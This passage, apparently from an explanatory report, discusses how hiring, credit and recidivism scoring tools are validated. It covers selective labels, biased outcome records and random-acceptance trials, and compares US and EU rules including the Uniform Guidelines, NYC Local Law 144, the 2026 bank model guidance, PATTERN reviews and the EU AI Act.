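Random acceptance in lending can harm borrowers even though they asked for the money. About 1,300 people, or 66% of Monedo's random sample, fell seriously behind, and its scoring would have kept many of them out of debt. At that default rate, a lender would lose about $80 per loan on the terms used earlier, not counting the damage to the borrowers' finances or credit records. A lender could promise to forgive the debts of anyone in the trial who struggles, but borrowers who know that may repay less, and the trial would no longer measure how people repay ordinary loans. Smaller loans would also limit the harm, but they would still distort the results, though less than debt forgiveness would.

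Cowgill's design is easier to defend. It only added interviews, and the company had no fixed number of vacancies, so an extra candidate did not take a job from anyone else. The main drawback was the time spent by interviewers and by candidates who failed. Cowgill notes that people sometimes regard deliberate randomisation as unethical, but the usual alternative may also be arbitrary. An application's success may depend on which screener happens to read it, and the company learns less from that kind of chance than from a planned experiment.

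### Random selection and biased outcomes

Random release removes the effect of the judge's choices but not the effect of policing. If courts in the two districts with unequal detection released people at random, the arrest rates would still be 10% in A and 5% in B, although 20% of people reoffend in both.

The same applies to hiring. Suppose a company interviews 100 men and 100 women chosen at random from the applicants it rejected, and 40 in each group could do the job well. If interviewers recognise all 40 of the men but only 30 of the women, a model trained on the results will rate women as weaker candidates. In Cowgill's mathematical model of hiring, once evaluators mark down one group's successes by more than a certain amount, no amount of randomness in who gets an interview lets the algorithm reduce the bias.

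An experiment therefore needs a sound measure of the outcome as well as random selection. The company could hire some of the randomly chosen candidates regardless of their interview results and compare their work, though this would cost far more than interviewing them. In the two districts, the courts would need a second source of data on crime, such as a survey of victims or confidential interviews with the people released.

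## What validation rules require evaluators to measure

Under most of the American and European rules on hiring, credit and reoffending tools, evaluators compare a tool's scores with recorded outcomes. One rule can be met without any outcomes, and none requires organisations to accept or release people at random. Some of the American rules changed during 2026, and one of the most important was nearly repealed.

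### Hiring tests and the Uniform Guidelines

Four US federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures in 1978. The Guidelines apply when a hiring test has an adverse impact, meaning that it rejects one group much more often than another. As a rule of thumb, a test has an adverse impact on a group if that group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, adverse impact can be illegal discrimination even if nobody intended it, unless the employer can justify the test. According to an analysis on the legal site Mondaq, the Guidelines require a formal validation study to show that the test is related to the job.

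In one common kind of study, the employer correlates test scores with a criterion, such as supervisors' ratings. This correlation only compares the test with a label. Under the Guidelines, as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2000), employers should also consider whether the criterion is biased. They should prepare rating methods and instructions carefully, and check every criterion for anything that would "unfairly alter scores of members of any group". These checks matter most when groups differ in measured performance.

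Suppose a hiring test has a correlation of 0.30 with supervisors' ratings, and women's ratings are lower than men's on average. An ordinary accuracy check would measure only this correlation. An employer following the Guidelines would also have to ask whether the difference in ratings reflects a difference in job performance, for instance by looking at sales or error counts. Following the Guidelines can therefore reveal label bias, but only if the employer looks for it and has a sound second measure, because the Guidelines don't require any particular statistical check.

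Employers must also keep test scores out of the judgments they validate the test against. If supervisors know who did well on the test, they may rate those people more highly, and the test will seem to predict good work. Cowgill's screeners similarly deferred to an algorithm. Hiding the scores from supervisors prevents this, but it doesn't help if the company gives high scorers better training, which changes how well they really work.

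The Guidelines are less helpful on rejected applicants. Study participants should, where feasible, be representative of the candidates normally available for the job. Employees who have already passed the employer's screening may not be, and the Guidelines don't require any estimate of how rejected applicants would have performed.

An employer can defend a test without outcome data by showing that it samples the job itself, as a typing test does for a typist. That defence is hard to use for a model that finds statistical patterns in résumés, because those patterns may not resemble the work.

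### The attempt to withdraw the Guidelines

In June 2026 the Justice Department announced that its Office of Legal Counsel had found the Guidelines unconstitutional. The office reasoned that the Guidelines pressure employers into racial discrimination by making employers liable for unequal results whatever their likely intent. According to the Mondaq analysis, the office's opinion also concludes that the validation requirements "radically deviate" from what Title VII demands, and that common selection procedures should be presumed lawful. If courts accept that view, many employers will have much less reason to collect evidence about job performance or check it for bias.

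The opinion does not have the force of law, and employers can still face claims over adverse impact, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). But other agencies have begun to act on it. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, removed references to the Guidelines from its hiring regulations. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, asked the White House to review a proposal to rescind the Guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

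The commission's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027, but the National Law Review noted that none had yet appeared. The EEOC said the rescission would not change how other agencies interpret the Guidelines. The Labor Department has a separate copy, which was still in federal regulations in mid-June 2026, according to *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)* in eCFR, the government's online edition of those regulations.

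### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, is narrower. Employers may use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has examined the tool for bias within the past year. The auditor's main calculation is

impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest group's selection rate

If the tool produces scores instead of decisions, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the overall median. The employer must publish the ratios for sex, race and ethnicity, but the law sets no minimum ratio.

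Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job, and a tool passes 300 of the men and 240 of the women. The impact ratio for women is 0.80. The tool may have learned from the ratings of prejudiced managers even though the women are just as capable, or fewer of the women may have a licence that the job requires. The ratio would be the same in both cases, so evaluators cannot tell from it whether the tool's labels were biased. A tool that gave applicants random scores would have ratios close to 1 but would be useless for finding good employees.

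The audit can still show that a tool treats groups differently, which may prompt an investigation. But it requires no data on anyone's job performance, so on its own it can't reveal biased labels, missing outcomes or effects of the decision on the outcome.

These audits also leave out age, a central issue in *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's screening software, which many large employers use, discriminated against him when he applied for more than a hundred jobs. In July 2024 a federal court in California let the case continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 it gave preliminary permission for other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. The court did not decide in either ruling whether Workday's recommendations predict how well people work.

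### What bank regulators ask about credit models

American bank regulators replaced their main guidance on models in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, calls for "outcomes analysis", which means comparing a model's outputs with the corresponding real-world outcomes. For a model that predicts default, those outcomes exist only for people who received a loan. The guidance does not mention rejected applicants, so a bank could follow it and still not know how accurate its model is for all applicants.

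Other parts of the guidance could lead a careful evaluator to the problem. Banks should start with a clear statement of a model's purpose, and their reviewers should examine its assumptions and the choice of data. A reviewer could then object that a model built only on borrowers' data is being used on all applicants. The guidance also suggests comparing a model with other models, but that won't reveal the problem if they were all trained on the same loans.

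The regulators define model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. Refusing a good applicant costs a bank the profit it would have made, but this loss never appears in its records of missed payments. A bank that looks only at defaults will notice a model that is too generous but may miss one that is too strict.

The guidance is also voluntary and aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators will not criticise a bank just for failing to follow it, but they can still act if poor management of models leads to illegal or unsafe practices.

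Regulators have known about the missing outcomes since at least 2004, when the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published the working paper *Specification and Informational Issues in Credit Scoring*. The paper examined whether models built only from granted loans suffer from selection bias, as well as the value of reject inference.

### The older credit-scoring guidance

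Until 2026, national banks also had more specific advice in the OCC's *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), which recommended that they track overrides, or decisions that go against the score. A low-side override is a loan to someone who scored below the cut-off, so the bank observes an outcome it would otherwise lack. The OCC wanted banks to record the reason for each override and monitor how the loans performed.

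Loans approved below the model's cut-off give some information about the people it would reject, but usually not enough. Suppose 1,000 applicants score below the cut-off, loan officers approve 50 of them, and 4 of those 50 (8%) default. If the officers chose people with large deposits at the bank, the other 950 may be much riskier. From the records alone, the default rate for all 1,000 could be anywhere from 0.4% to 95.4%. The bank would learn far more by choosing the 50 at random.

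Some banks sent applicants with middling scores, say between 190 and 210, to a loan officer and left them out of the override figures. The OCC also objected to this omission and advised banks to measure overrides from the upper score, 210, because decisions in this range show how well the scorecard judges marginal applicants.

A model could pass the usual check while its predictions were badly wrong. The OCC noted that developers often call a model valid as long as it still ranks borrowers correctly by risk. In its example, accounts with a score of 200 include 60 good ones for every bad one when the model is built, and only 30 later. The share of bad accounts has risen from about 1.6% to 3.2%, but borrowers with higher scores are still safer, so the model passes. A bank that compared predicted with actual default rates would catch this change among its borrowers.

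Under the OCC's 1997 advice, a bank could justify using a variable that put a protected group at a disadvantage if the variable was statistically related to loan performance and had an understandable relationship to an applicant's creditworthiness. But loan performance is the record, and by the theorem on extra features, a variable related to the record can still make predictions of the target worse. Requiring an understandable relationship gave some protection against this, but it depended on the examiner's judgment.

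The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew the 1997 guidance when the new joint guidance came out in April, and the new text has no equivalent instructions on tracking loans below the cut-off. The agencies plan to seek public comment on how banks use AI. Later in 2026, the OCC (2026) published a framework for examining banks' use of AI, which it calls "Super Intelligence", in activities including credit decisions. That framework is mainly for generative models and AI agents, so the April guidance remains the main reference for an ordinary credit-scoring model.

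### Validating the federal prison risk score

Federal prisons use a risk score called PATTERN (Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs), which affects whether prisoners can use earned credits to leave prison early. The First Step Act of 2018 requires the Justice Department to review and validate the system every year. The department must also look for unwarranted differences in recidivism between demographic groups in the same risk category.

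In PATTERN's validation studies, a person counts as reoffending if arrested or returned to federal custody within three years of release. A separate scale predicts arrests for violence. The published AUCs have mostly been between 0.7 and 0.8, so when tested against these records, PATTERN ranks people about as well as COMPAS ranked defendants in Broward County, or better.

Comparing groups in the same risk category tests calibration, the standard that COMPAS's defenders preferred. This test can show that a category means a higher chance of arrest for one group than for another. A tool that accurately predicted arrest rates in the two districts with unequal detection would pass, so the test can't reveal unequal policing. Returns to custody, like breaches of parole, also depend partly on how closely officers supervise people.

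Selective labels are a smaller problem here than in bail decisions because most federal prisoners are eventually released. But the recorded outcome, which follows a particular sentence and perhaps training in prison, does not show how the same person would have behaved if released two years earlier, which is close to what a decision about early release requires.

### Data and accuracy under the EU AI Act

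The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers all three fields. Its high-risk category includes most systems that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness, along with tools that help law enforcement authorities assess the risk of reoffending. The Act also bans using profiling or personality traits alone to predict whether someone will commit a crime.

Article 10 requires the data for high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. Developers must also state what they assume the data measure and represent. None of the American rules described here addresses the difference between a record and a target as directly. A company that trains a model on managers' ratings would have to state what it assumes the ratings represent, such as the quality of people's work, and a regulator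 could then ask for its reasons.

Developers must examine their data for possible biases and identify gaps, so a thorough review of a credit model would mention the rejected applicants. But the Act doesn't require a second measurement of the outcome or a trial with people the system would reject. The requirement for data "free of errors" also doesn't ensure that the label is a good measure of the outcome, since an arrest file can record every arrest correctly and still miss most crimes.

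Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which developers must state in the instructions for use. An AUC calculated from recorded defaults or ratings could probably satisfy these requirements. If a system keeps learning after release, its developers must also reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence future inputs. This rule would apply to policing software that updates itself with arrests from the areas it selected. It is less clear whether it would apply to a lender that builds a new model each year from the loans its old model approved, though the effect could be the same.

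The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, partly because the technical standards were not ready.

### The rules compared

| Rule | Evidence required | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform Guidelines | A validation study if a test has adverse impact, and a check of the criterion for bias | Label bias, if the employer has a sound second measure; test scores influencing ratings | How rejected applicants would have worked |
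| Local Law 144 | Selection or scoring rates by sex, race and ethnicity | None of the three gaps, only unequal results | Biased labels, missing outcomes and effects of the decision |
| 2026 bank guidance (voluntary) | Predictions compared with outcomes, and a review of data and assumptions | Wrong predictions about borrowers; missing applicants, if a reviewer raises them | How rejected applicants would have repaid; whether the loan's terms caused defaults |
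| First Step Act reviews of PATTERN | Arrests and returns to custody, compared across groups in the same risk category | Scores that misstate a group's recorded recidivism | Crimes without an arrest; effects of prison and supervision |
| EU AI Act | Stated assumptions about the data, a review of biases and gaps, and a declared level of accuracy | Potentially all three gaps, depending on how thorough the review is | The size of any gap, because the Act requires no second measurement or trial |
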